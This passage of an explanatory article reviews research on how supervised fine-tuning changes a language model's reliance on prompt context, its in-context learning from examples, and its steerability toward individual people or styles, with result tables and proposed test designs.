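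Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 4 in both examples, S is 0 for Emmy and 12 for Einstein, and 99 wrong answers each score 0. The table shows the pushes at the start and after one large training step towards the context.

| Attention on context | Example | Probability of "violin" | Push towards context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Emmy | 0.07 | +0.93 |
| 0.50 | Einstein | 0.97 | −0.06 |
| 0.95 | Emmy | 0.31 | +0.13 |
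| 0.95 | Einstein | 0.45 | −0.21 |

The step towards the context helps on the Emmy example but hurts on the Einstein example, so the Einstein example now moves the model back towards the subject more strongly than the Emmy example moves it towards the context. Training examples with no context, such as plain trivia questions, also move the model towards the subject.

In the Afghanistan item, the passage favours "Herat" and the word "Afghanistan" favours "Kabul", so the probability of "Herat" rises and falls with the model's attention to the passage. The reversal in the toy model depends on one very large step, whereas the decline in real models was gradual, so the toy model's arithmetic is a better guide to the direction of each change than to its timing.

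### Two remedies and their limits

The same formula suggests counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding training examples in which the context contradicts the model's memory. Suppose a passage gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, and the training response is also Chiang Mai. The word "Thailand" favours Bangkok, which is the wrong answer here, so the example pushes attention towards the passage. Goyal and colleagues tried this with question-answering passages in which a false name replaced the true one.

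They added such examples to Alpaca, equal to 10% of the original data. Context reliance improved notably on the biographies, which resemble the added passages, but not on the quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. The researchers attribute this drop to the mismatch between SQuAD's true passages and training that discouraged true answers. But a model that had simply learned to read the passage would have kept its SQuAD score, since the passage always contains the answer. The model may have learned something cruder, such as avoiding the answer it remembers. In TULU, the added examples amounted to only 1% of the data. SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but results on the biographies improved very little and context reliance kept falling.

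The other remedy limits which weights can change. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine where attention goes, and the value matrix determines what information each token contributes. Training the value matrix lets the model memorise new links between subjects and answers, so Goyal and colleagues updated only the query and key matrices. Context reliance improved on the invented world events but not on the biographies or the quotations, and standard benchmark scores could fall because fewer weights were trained.

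Filtering out examples the model can answer from memory worked better, but it lowered benchmark scores compared with training on all of Alpaca. It also requires data that stores the context separately from the request, and many instruction collections do not separate the two.

### Short falsehoods and longer passages

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released. The researchers gave the models each false fact in two forms. The short form is a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", followed by the same sentence with the last word left for the model to fill in. The long form is a coherent passage in which Messi is a professional basketball player drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

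| Model | Form of the falsehood | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | One sentence | 0.675 | 0.263 | −0.412 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Passage | 0.983 | 0.954 | −0.029 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | One sentence | 0.645 | 0.220 | −0.425 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Passage | 1.000 | 0.878 | −0.122 |
| Gemma 3 4B | One sentence | 0.870 | 0.369 | −0.501 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Passage | 0.997 | 0.992 | −0.005 |

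When the prompt stated a falsehood in one sentence, context reliance fell by 41 to 50 points, mostly because the models gave the true answer instead. In Gemma, replies that gave neither answer rose from 0 to 48 out of 870, which accounts for only a small part of its 50-point fall. When the prompt used a passage, reliance barely changed in Llama and Gemma but fell by 12 points in Qwen.

The small changes with passages are partly a ceiling effect. The base models followed the passages almost every time, which left little room to see a difference. Llama's failures to follow a passage nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.6%, but this appears in the table as a drop of only 3 points. The two forms also differ in repetition and format, as well as coherence. The passages repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, and either could account for some of the gap.

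The models are small, and 61% to 70% of the facts concern which sport an athlete plays. The tuned models had completed all their post-training, so the comparison covers every stage of it, not just SFT. Pandere and colleagues used no chat template, so their result differs from the loss that Wang and colleagues mostly removed by leaving the template out.

The falls also look different from those in Goyal and colleagues' TULU run, where Llama 2 finished slightly above its starting point. The choice of prompt probably matters, because an unfinished sentence suits a base model, while an instruction template puts it at a disadvantage. One study may have started from an unusually high baseline and the other from an unusually low one.

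Du and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They worded 3,462 false statements in 19 ways and found that instruction-tuned models generally followed the statements about as often as their base versions, or less often. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed them 18.1% more often. They kept only the facts that each model knew, so every item was a real conflict, but a base model and its tuned version may have faced different questions.

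### The same attention heads with different weights

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which can each attend to different tokens. Earlier research had found that some heads in the later layers mainly carry information from the prompt, while others mainly retrieve stored facts. Pandere and colleagues wanted to know whether instruction training shifts the choice between prompt and memory to new heads, which they call rewiring, or changes the strength of the existing heads, which they call gating.

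The researchers scored each attention head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model from one answer to the other, then compared the ten highest-scoring heads before and after tuning. For one-sentence falsehoods, eight of the ten stayed the same in Llama, and nine did in both Qwen and Gemma. Two random lists of ten would rarely share more than one head. The connections between components changed more, especially in Qwen, but not enough to meet the threshold for rewiring that the researchers had set in advance.

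A high score could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also tested the heads by ablation (disabling part of a model to see what changes). They replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their average values, which removes any prompt-specific information those heads contribute.

| Model | Fall in context reliance, base | Fall in context reliance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 points | 10 points |
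| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41 points | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83 points | 34 points |

Disabling five randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed reliance by 3 points or less on average. The falls are smaller in the tuned models mainly because their reliance was lower to begin with. In Gemma, for example, the tuned version followed the false sentence 37% of the time, and the ablation removed nearly all of that. Disabling the five strongest memory heads raised reliance by 4 to 25 points.

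The ablation is good evidence that the same heads influence the choice before and after tuning. The researchers infer from this overlap and the change in behaviour that a change in the heads' strength caused the fall in reliance, but the ablation is weaker evidence for that. A more direct test would be to set the base model's heads to the strengths found in the tuned model and check whether its reliance falls by the same amount.

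### A defect or reasonable doubt

Pandere and colleagues consider it right for a model to reject an unsupported falsehood. A user who pastes in a web page does not want one planted sentence to change the model's answer. They acknowledge that the same habit can make a model less likely to accept a short but true update. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), the source of their test facts, treats both behaviours as legitimate goals. A model should rely on its memory when the context is misleading and on the context when its memory is out of date.

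The effects of wording give some support to the idea of reasonable doubt. Du and colleagues found that models followed a false statement more often when the prompt attributed it to an authority or introduced it with "Suppose". They followed it less often when the prompt said that the user's brother believed it or that it "might" be true. A careful reader would make similar distinctions. But models were also more easily persuaded by emotional outbursts and by sentences phrased as if for a small child, neither of which is evidence. These results average over base and tuned models, so they do not show that tuning taught the distinctions.

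The passages in Pandere and colleagues' test are also evidence against the idea that the tuned models reject false statements out of reasonable doubt. In one passage, Tokyo is the capital of Russia, supposedly according to the Russian government's website. A sceptical reader would reject this as readily as the one-sentence version, but the tuned models nearly always accepted such passages. Their doubt therefore depends heavily on how the falsehood is presented.

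Some of the fall in measured context reliance may come from reduced copying rather than from doubt or neglect of the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that models become more likely to produce a sentence if it appears in the prompt, even when it does not answer the question. For example, a model that has just read "Paris is part of France" is more likely to repeat that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. The one-sentence prompts about Messi encourage this kind of copying, since the model only has to finish a sentence it has just seen. If tuning reduces copying, measured context reliance will fall even though the model understands the prompt as well as before.

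The case for calling the decline in reliance on the prompt a defect is strongest on tasks that give the model no reason to doubt the prompt. A request for a quotation that ends in "heavy" contains no false claim, yet Goyal and colleagues saw reliance fall on that task too. They also saw it fall when the prompt told the model to use only the supplied context. A decline on the biographies alone would be much less worrying, because it is reasonable to doubt a biography in which Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa.

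Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that the same model can rely on context too little in one task and too much in another. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with it. When they told it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a supporting passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Relying more on context would reduce the first error but increase the second, so a single measure of context reliance cannot distinguish them.

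Released assistants can still accept a false claim given without support, even after instruction training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five assistants by putting one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models had known only 40% to 62% of the answers beforehand, so many items were not real conflicts, but these three followed the sentence almost as often on the best-known facts. The study did not include base models, so it cannot show what tuning changed.

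### Test items that separate the explanations

A useful test includes prompts where doubt is reasonable and prompts where it is not. In the items below, the quotation and the sentence about Paris come from the studies above, and the rest are illustrations.

| Item | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare false claim | "The capital of Russia is Tokyo. What is the capital of Russia?" | Moscow, ideally with a correction |
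| Updated fact | A dated airline notice with a new baggage fee | The new fee |
| Fictional premise | "In my novel, Tokyo is the capital of Russia. Where does the Russian parliament meet?" | Tokyo |
| Private document | A company handbook in which the financial year starts in July, with a question about the first quarter | July to September |
| Requested wording | "Absence makes the heart grow", to end in "heavy" | heavy |
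| Irrelevant sentence | "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?" | Japan |

If SFT has made a model reasonably skeptical, the model will follow fewer unsupported false claims but will still use the airline notice, the novel, the handbook and the requested ending. If SFT has made the model neglect context, it will also do worse on those four items. If SFT has mainly reduced copying, the model should also make fewer mistakes after irrelevant sentences.

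The updates should be real changes that happened after the parent model's training data ended, so that the answer in the prompt is true and a model that rejects it is wrong. Private documents more often contradict a default than a stored fact. For example, a company handbook that wasn't in the training data may say that the financial year starts in April, while most of the financial years in that data started in January. The company decides when its own financial year starts, so the model has no good reason to overrule the handbook.

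Testers should also vary the length of a claim separately from the evidence for it. Comparing a bare claim repeated four times with a single sentence that names a source would help show which feature of Pandere and colleagues' long passages persuaded the models.

**Reversing the instruction.** The same false sentence can also appear under two opposite instructions, as in Jeripity Venkata's study. Told to use only the document, all five assistants gave its answer on essentially every question. Told to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 still gave the document's answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The difference between the two rates measures how well the user can control which source the model uses:

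control = P(document's answer | told to use the document) − P(document's answer | told to use own knowledge)

This is 94 points for GPT-5.5 and 29 for DeepSeek. Suppose a developer measures it before and after SFT, on facts that both checkpoints know. If reliance on bare claims falls while control stays the same, SFT has changed the model's default, but the user can still override it. If control falls too, the user has lost some of that ability, whichever source the model now prefers.

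**Correcting an earlier answer.** Users often supply a document only after the model has given a wrong or outdated answer. Jeripity Venkata tested this by letting each model answer first, then presenting the false sentence as a new source that contradicted the answer. Claude's rate of following the false sentence fell from 99.1% to 85.1%, and GPT-5.5's from 98.4% to 84.0%. Both models followed it less often when it contradicted well-known facts. That is desirable when the sentence is false, but the same test with real updates would show whether a user can still correct the model after it has answered.

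## Testing whether the model learns from examples in the prompt

Solved examples in a prompt rarely contradict anything the model remembers. They show it what to do with the next input, so a test of in-context learning measures how much better the model does with them than without them. The tester picks a task that is absent from the fine-tuning data and puts the same questions to the parent and the fine-tuned model, first with no examples (zero-shot) and then with a few (few-shot):

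gain = accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples

Suppose examples in the prompt raise the parent model's score from 30% to 70%, but raise the fine-tuned model's score only from 30% to 45%. SFT would then have cut the gain from 40 points to 15.

### Reading the gain beside its baseline

The gain from adding examples is easy to misread when two models have different accuracies without them. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested released models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% with no examples and 95.4% with eight. The instruction-tuned version went from about 58% to 91.5%. Its gain was about seven times as large only because it did so badly without examples, and its final accuracy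 was still lower. The researchers also sampled answers differently from the two kinds of model, which may explain some of the gap. Testers should therefore report accuracy with and without examples, as well as the difference.

Tasks on which both models score near chance without examples avoid most of this trouble. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, created one by asking a model which of four ranges an exam question's word count fell in, instead of asking for the answer. Without examples, their model scored 26.67%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

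The parent model must also be able to learn the task from examples in the prompt. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the model reads a list of steps and decides whether they lead back to the start. They swapped the labels, so that "No" meant the steps did lead back. An untuned Gemma 2 model struggled badly to learn the swap from examples, so a fine-tuned model's failure on the same test would not show that it had lost an ability.

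Finally, it helps to record whether each reply has the right form, separately from whether it is correct. For example, a model that answers a trivia question with "True" has given the wrong kind of answer rather than misremembered the right one.

### One answer format for every task

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) found this failure in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task in which the model answers "True" or "False" to indicate whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they also gave the model prompts for other tasks, each with one solved example, to test it. After 300 steps, 90% of its replies to trivia prompts were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to English-to-German translation prompts were also "True" or "False".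 When given an example summary and asked to summarize a news story about a Grand Prix, the model replied "True".

The table gives some of the scores with one example in the prompt, except for RTE itself, which was tested with no examples. It includes ProMoT, the researchers' own two-stage method. The translation and summary scores measure overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
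|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the trained task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB, a similar task | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of eight unseen tasks | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced scores on six of the eight unseen tasks to almost zero. The average fell by only two points, though, because the score on CB, which has the same answer format as RTE, rose by 27 points.

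Wang, Si and colleagues call the cause "format specialisation". They use "format" to mean anything the training outputs have in common, such as language, length, style, punctuation or capitalisation. When every example shares a format, the model learns to produce it regardless of the prompt.

A second run, on English-to-French translation, suggests how much ability this can hide. With four examples in the prompt, the model scored 8.8 on English-to-German translation before fine-tuning, 0.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 15.6 after ProMoT. The French data could evidently teach the model something useful for German, but the model with ordinary fine-tuning could not show it, perhaps because it kept writing French.

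*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) distinguishes format specialisation from over-fitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new examples of the same task. The paper adds that format specialisation often starts early and may leave deeper knowledge intact. Testing on held-out examples of the trained task will not reveal format specialisation, because those examples are also in the trained format.

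The pattern persists in newer models. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on short factual answers, their program could extract no answer from 45% of replies to a set of hard reasoning tasks, up from 6%. Scores on MMLU, which they took from the probabilities of the four options, stayed within three points. One model, asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, replied with a single sentence and used capitals. These prompts tested instruction following rather than learning from examples, but the replies resembled the training answers, as mT5's did.

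### Why the format comes first

To find out when the model learns the format, Wang, Si and colleagues shuffled the labels in a copy of the RTE data. In this copy, a pair of sentences no longer predicts its label, so the model can only learn that the output should be "True" or "False". For the same batch of inputs, they computed one gradient on the real labels and another on the shuffled labels. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

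At the start of training, the similarity was about 1, meaning the real labels were changing the weights in almost the same way random labels would have. After 400 steps on the real data, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and by then nearly all the replies to trivia prompts were "True" or "False".

The loss function makes this order likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the pretrained model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.001 each. The loss on either label is then about 6.9. A model that has learned only the format, and gives each label a probability of 0.5, has a loss of about 0.7. Learning the format removes about 90% of the loss before the model has learned anything about whether one sentence follows from another.

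The gradients show when the change happens but do not prove that it causes the loss of in-context learning. The stronger evidence for causation is that the loss mostly disappears when the format can be learned outside the model's own weights.

### Giving the format its own parameters

ProMoT first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, which is a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt is too small to learn most of the task but large enough to learn the format. ProMoT then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it attached, so training is less likely to store the format in the model's weights. After training, the user keeps the soft prompt for the trained task and removes it for everything else.

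As the table shows, this training preserved performance on trivia and summaries, and RTE accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The score for translation into German, already low, still fell by half. In the French run, ProMoT reduced the one-example summary score from 6.4 to 1.5, so the method does not protect every task.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

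| Training on RTE | TriviaQA with one example |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt and model trained together | 0.8 |
| Random soft prompt, never trained | 0.8 |
| No soft prompt, but a solved RTE example in every training prompt | 0.0 |
| ProMoT with a solved RTE example in every training prompt | 17.8 |

The third result matters most to anyone hoping to preserve in-context learning by training on prompts with examples. Those examples all ended in "True" or "False" as well, so a model that ignored them would still have used the right format.

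Adding a second task helped some scores more than others. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of RTE and English-to-French translation, the model scored 15.8 on trivia, close to the pretrained model's score, but only 0.9 on English-to-German translation and 0.4 on news summaries. With ProMoT on the same mix, the English-to-German score was 18.8. All these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and mT5 was a weak few-shot learner even before fine-tuning.

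### A model simple enough to solve

Lee, Sohn and Lee show that fine-tuning can destroy in-context learning even when every task has the same output format, so format cannot fully explain the loss. They study a model small enough for them to calculate its best possible weights exactly.

Each task in this setting is a list of d hidden coefficients, θ. An input x is a list of d random numbers, and its answer y is θ·x (each coefficient times its input, added up) plus some noise. The prompt contains n pairs of x and y from one task, followed by a new x whose answer is blank. The model has a single attention layer without the usual step that makes the attention weights add up to one. The query and key matrices, merged into one here, again determine how much attention each item in the prompt gets, by comparing it with the new input. The value matrix determines what each item contributes.

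Pretraining covers many random tasks, always with examples. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, and pretraining prompts are long, the best model predicts

[ y₁(x₁·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x) ] / (n + 1)

The prediction is an average of the examples' answers, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the new one. With enough examples, it approaches θ·x, the right answer for the task the examples came from. With no examples, the prediction is always zero, because the coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive.

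Fine-tuning then trains the model to perform one task, θ₀, without examples in the prompt. The comparison uses zero noise, d = 16 and a signal of 1, so always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 1. The opposite task in the table is θ₀ with every sign reversed.

| Training | No examples, trained task | Many examples, trained task | Many examples, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
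| All weights, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot loss | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot and few-shot losses | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

When all weights are fine-tuned, the value matrix stores θ₀, and the query-key matrix no longer compares inputs but gives every item the same weight. This is ideal when the prompt has no examples, because the new input is then the only item. But each added example makes an equally weighted contribution that is unrelated to the new input. In one of the optimal solutions, a single example raises the error from 0 to 1.25. With many examples, the contributions cancel out, the prediction shrinks to zero and the error settles at 1. This happens even on the task the model was trained on, so the cause is not an unfamiliar task.

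When only the value matrix is fine-tuned, the frozen query-key matrix still compares inputs. The value matrix learns to contribute θ₀/(d + 4), which is θ₀/20 here. With no examples, the new input is matched against itself. The strength of that match varies between inputs, so the prediction is a little too large or too small, and the error is 2/(d + 4) = 0.1. With many examples, the model predicts from the correct coefficients plus θ₀/20, and the error is (1/20)² = 0.0025 on any task.

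If training adds a few-shot loss, which rewards good predictions when the prompt contains examples from θ₀, the model scales the contribution from the examples down to 19/20. On the trained task, this and the 1/20 from memory add up to exactly 1, the correct value. On the opposite task, the contribution from the examples changes sign but the one from memory doesn't, so the model gives −19/20 + 1/20 = −18/20 instead of −1. The squared error is (1/10)² = 0.01, four times the error without the few-shot loss.

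These few-shot errors assume an unlimited number of examples. With d = 16, the pretrained model does worse with 1 to 14 examples than with none, so the table describes much longer prompts than most users write. Many value matrices are equally good at the trained task with no examples, and the value-matrix results depend on the researchers' choice of the one closest to the pretrained weights. The analysis also leaves out the many layers, ordinary attention and other components of real models.

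### What happened in a real model

Lee, Sohn and Lee also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, with written reasoning, and tested it with zero and seven examples in the prompt. They applied LoRA to different attention matrices.

| Weights trained | Humanities, 0 examples | Humanities, 7 examples | Science and maths, 0 examples | Science and maths, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
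| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Key | 66.4% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| Value | 70.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Value, with few-shot loss | 69.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 65.3% |

The main prediction held. Examples in the prompt raised accuracy on humanities by 6.5 points for the parent but lowered it by 3.2 points for the model with all three matrices trained, even though that model had trained on humanities. Adding the few-shot loss slightly raised few-shot accuracy on humanities and lowered it by 6 points on science and mathematics, also as predicted.

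The case for training only the value matrix is weaker. Adding examples to the prompt still lowered that model's humanities score by 2.5 points. Training only the key matrix kept more of the few-shot accuracy in both subjects, although it improved the trained subject by less than half as much. The test had 1,000 questions across four subject areas. If the areas were similar in size, a change of 4 points is about ten questions, and many differences between methods are smaller than that. On the word-count task, the value-only model scored 47.8% with seven examples and the model with all three matrices trained scored 46.6%, a gap the researchers call supportive rather than conclusive.

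The last row also shows how misleading the gain can be. Examples raised that model's accuracy on science and mathematics by 13 points, by far the largest gain in the table. But it was still the worst model in both columns, and it gained so much only because its accuracy without examples had fallen sharply.

Goyal and colleagues froze the value matrix to counter falling context reliance, which is the opposite of the advice here. But they were testing whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it has memorized. According to the theory, fine-tuning damages learning from examples by changing how the model matches inputs, which the query and key matrices control.

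### Training with examples in the prompt

Another approach is to put solved examples into the fine-tuning prompts, so that the model practises using them. Bornschein and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 models on 23 hard reasoning tasks, fine-tuning a separate model for each task. The average accuracies for the nine-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | 30 examples available | About 150 available |
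|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | 68.7% | 78.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the first example in the prompt, and using more than about five did not help further. The method clearly works well for the task a model is tuned on, but the researchers tested each model only on that task, so the results do not show whether it could still learn a different task from examples in the prompt. They contrast their work with earlier studies that trained one model on many tasks with examples and found improvement on unseen tasks. One of those studies also replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary ones, so the model had to infer each label's meaning from the prompt.

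The choice of examples matters a great deal even within a single task. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian, and also tested database queries and the parsing of commands. They sorted the test prompts by how closely the nearest example resembled the sentence to be translated. When a very similar example was present, models fine-tuned without any examples did worse than the untuned base model. Although fine-tuning had improved their translation, it had made them worse at using a helpful example.

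Training with randomly chosen examples made this worse. Accuracy barely depended on how useful the examples in the test prompt were, and when they included a close match, it was lower than for models trained without examples. A random sentence pair rarely helps translate another sentence, so the model learned to ignore the examples.

### Copying the example instead of solving the query

An alternative is to retrieve the most similar examples for each training prompt. Models trained this way did use close matches, but in most settings they did worse when no close match was available. They also sometimes copied the translation from an example. One model, asked for the Lithuanian translation of a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials, returned the translation of "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", which was the first example in its prompt. Another model, asked to translate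 a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report into Tamil, returned the translation of an example about a fire at an Iraqi prison, although the two sentences shared only the word "Iraq".

To tell copying from real use of the examples, Malu and colleagues add a paraphrase of the query to the prompt and then shuffle the answers so that every example has the wrong one. A model that matches inputs will give the answer now attached to the paraphrase, since that example is most like the query, while a model that copies indiscriminately may give the answer from any other example. Training with similar examples left more indiscriminate copying than training with random ones. No real prompt looks like this, so the researchers treat the probe as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often users would see copying.

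Their remedy is to vary how closely the examples resemble the query:

- Half of the training prompts contain random examples.
- A quarter contain the most similar examples available.
- A quarter contain one example chosen for its similarity, with the rest random.
- In a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the query, with the correct answer, replaces one example.

Models trained on this mixture were among the best at every level of similarity. On the Iraq sentence, the mixture-trained model did attempt a translation, though it mistranslated the study group as journalists.

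The evidence is stronger for some parts of the recipe than for others. Without the paraphrases, accuracy fell when the test prompt contained a very close match. But a plain mixture of random prompts and similar prompts did as well as the full recipe when the researchers left paraphrases out of both, so the prompts with a single similar example may add little. The tests also used at most five examples and always came from the task the model had trained on. They measure whether a model can use new examples of a familiar task, which matters to a company that keeps collecting corrected translations, but not whether it can learn a new task from the prompt.

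A developer can use the design for either purpose by running each checkpoint with random examples, with examples similar to the query, and with random examples plus one close match. Copying is easy to detect in the same runs. If no example has the same correct answer as the query, any reply that repeats an example's answer word for word is a copy.

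## Testing whether the model adapts to a person, persona or style

Most of the tests so far have one right answer per question. Measuring in-context steerability, the ability to adapt to a new person or style, requires questions with many possible answers, such as what a particular customer will choose. Sorensen and colleagues test steerability separately from the skills a model already has, because a model can keep those skills and still lose steerability. Once a few examples have shown the model which existing skill to use, further examples add little, but each additional survey answer from one person can reveal something new about them.

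### Predicting one person's next answer

One test uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their lives and beliefs. The prompt lists a respondent's earlier answers, and the model must predict the next one. One respondent, from Serbia, belonged to no sports club, had no confidence at all in the press, was "not very happy" and worried "a good deal" about a terrorist attack. This person also answered "a good deal" when asked about a civil war.

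A good predictor starts from how people in general answer, then adjusts to the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that respondents are either worriers, who give a worried answer to 80% of questions about threats, or calm people, who do so 20% of the time. Each worried answer then makes the odds that the respondent is a worrier four times as high. The table compares two models that update correctly, one starting with equal probabilities for the two types and the other with a 99% probability that the respondent is calm.

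| Worried answers in the prompt | Chance of another, even prior | Chance of another, strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 21% |
| 1 | 68% | 22% |
| 3 | 79% | 44% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |

After one worried answer, the model with the strong prior has hardly changed its prediction. It almost catches up after five, but many prompts don't contain five relevant answers. A model that ignored the answers would look the same after the first answer but would still be at 21% after the fifth. Testers should therefore score predictions separately for each number of earlier answers.

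### Results in three model families

The survey is part of Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks concern one person's opinions, film ratings or judgements about sarcasm. In others, the model has to produce more items of the same kind, such as haikus, or more draws from a random process, such as a biased coin.

Sorensen's team compared the base and released assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They filled up to 1,024 tokens with a task description and examples, and scored each model on every example given the ones before it. They tested the base models with one plain prompt format. For the assistants, they also tried two chat formats and kept whichever of the three worked best for each model. Llama did best with the plain format, and Gemma and Qwen with a chat format that included detailed instructions. An unsuitable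 format therefore probably does not explain the assistants' losses.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assistant worse | No clear difference | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steerability tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Accuracy on ordinary capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Loss on free-text steerability tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |

The published counts in the first two rows add up to 75 and 23, each one short of its total. The capability tasks, which include MMLU and reading comprehension, used the same set-up, so the assistants had not simply become worse at handling prompts with examples. Two of the assistants' seven gains in steerability came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what developers train assistants on.

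These are released assistants, so the comparison mixes the effects of SFT with those of preference training and reinforcement learning. It also averages over prompts with different numbers of examples and leaves out prompts with none, so an assistant could score lower because it responds less to the examples or because its guess before seeing any was worse. Replacing one respondent's earlier answers with another's, while keeping the question the same, would directly measure how much the assistant responds to the examples.

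### Overconfidence

On the World Values Survey, accuracy changed much less than the loss. The table includes models trained with Spectrum Tuning, the researchers' own method.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Gemma | Assistant | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
| Gemma | Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |
| Qwen | Base | 41.1% | 1.74 | 0.020 |
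| Qwen | Assistant | 40.6% | 4.35 | 0.191 |
| Qwen | Spectrum-tuned | 44.3% | 1.48 | 0.017 |
| Llama | Base | 41.6% | 1.57 | 0.012 |
| Llama | Assistant | 39.4% | 1.76 | 0.024 |
| Llama | Spectrum-tuned | 41.7% | 1.42 | 0.005 |

The Gemma assistant picked the right answer almost as often as its base model did. But the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer was below 2%, compared with about 22% for the base model.

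Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is always 90% sure and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. To calculate the error, the tester sorts predictions into ten bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band. The Gemma and Qwen assistants were worse calibrated than their base models on all five test sets. The Llama assistant was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five, so becoming an assistant does not always make a model overconfident.

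A rise in loss is weak evidence that a model has stopped using the examples, because the loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. A model could use them well and still assign too much probability to its answer. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so the 35 falls in accuracy are better evidence of lost steerability than the larger changes in loss.

### Less variety

Overconfidence also makes a model repeat itself. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, such as naming a US state or a prime number. Each model answered 100 times, and they counted the distinct valid answers. The averages across the three families were:

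| Prompt | Base | Assistant | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When the prompt contained only a description, the base models did worst because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid. Adding three examples to the prompt largely fixed this. The assistants nearly always gave valid answers but kept repeating the same few. A higher temperature makes sampling more random and could add variety, so the researchers tested each model at eight temperatures. With each model at its best temperature, the Spectrum-tuned version still produced more distinct valid answers than the others in eight of nine combinations of model family and prompt.

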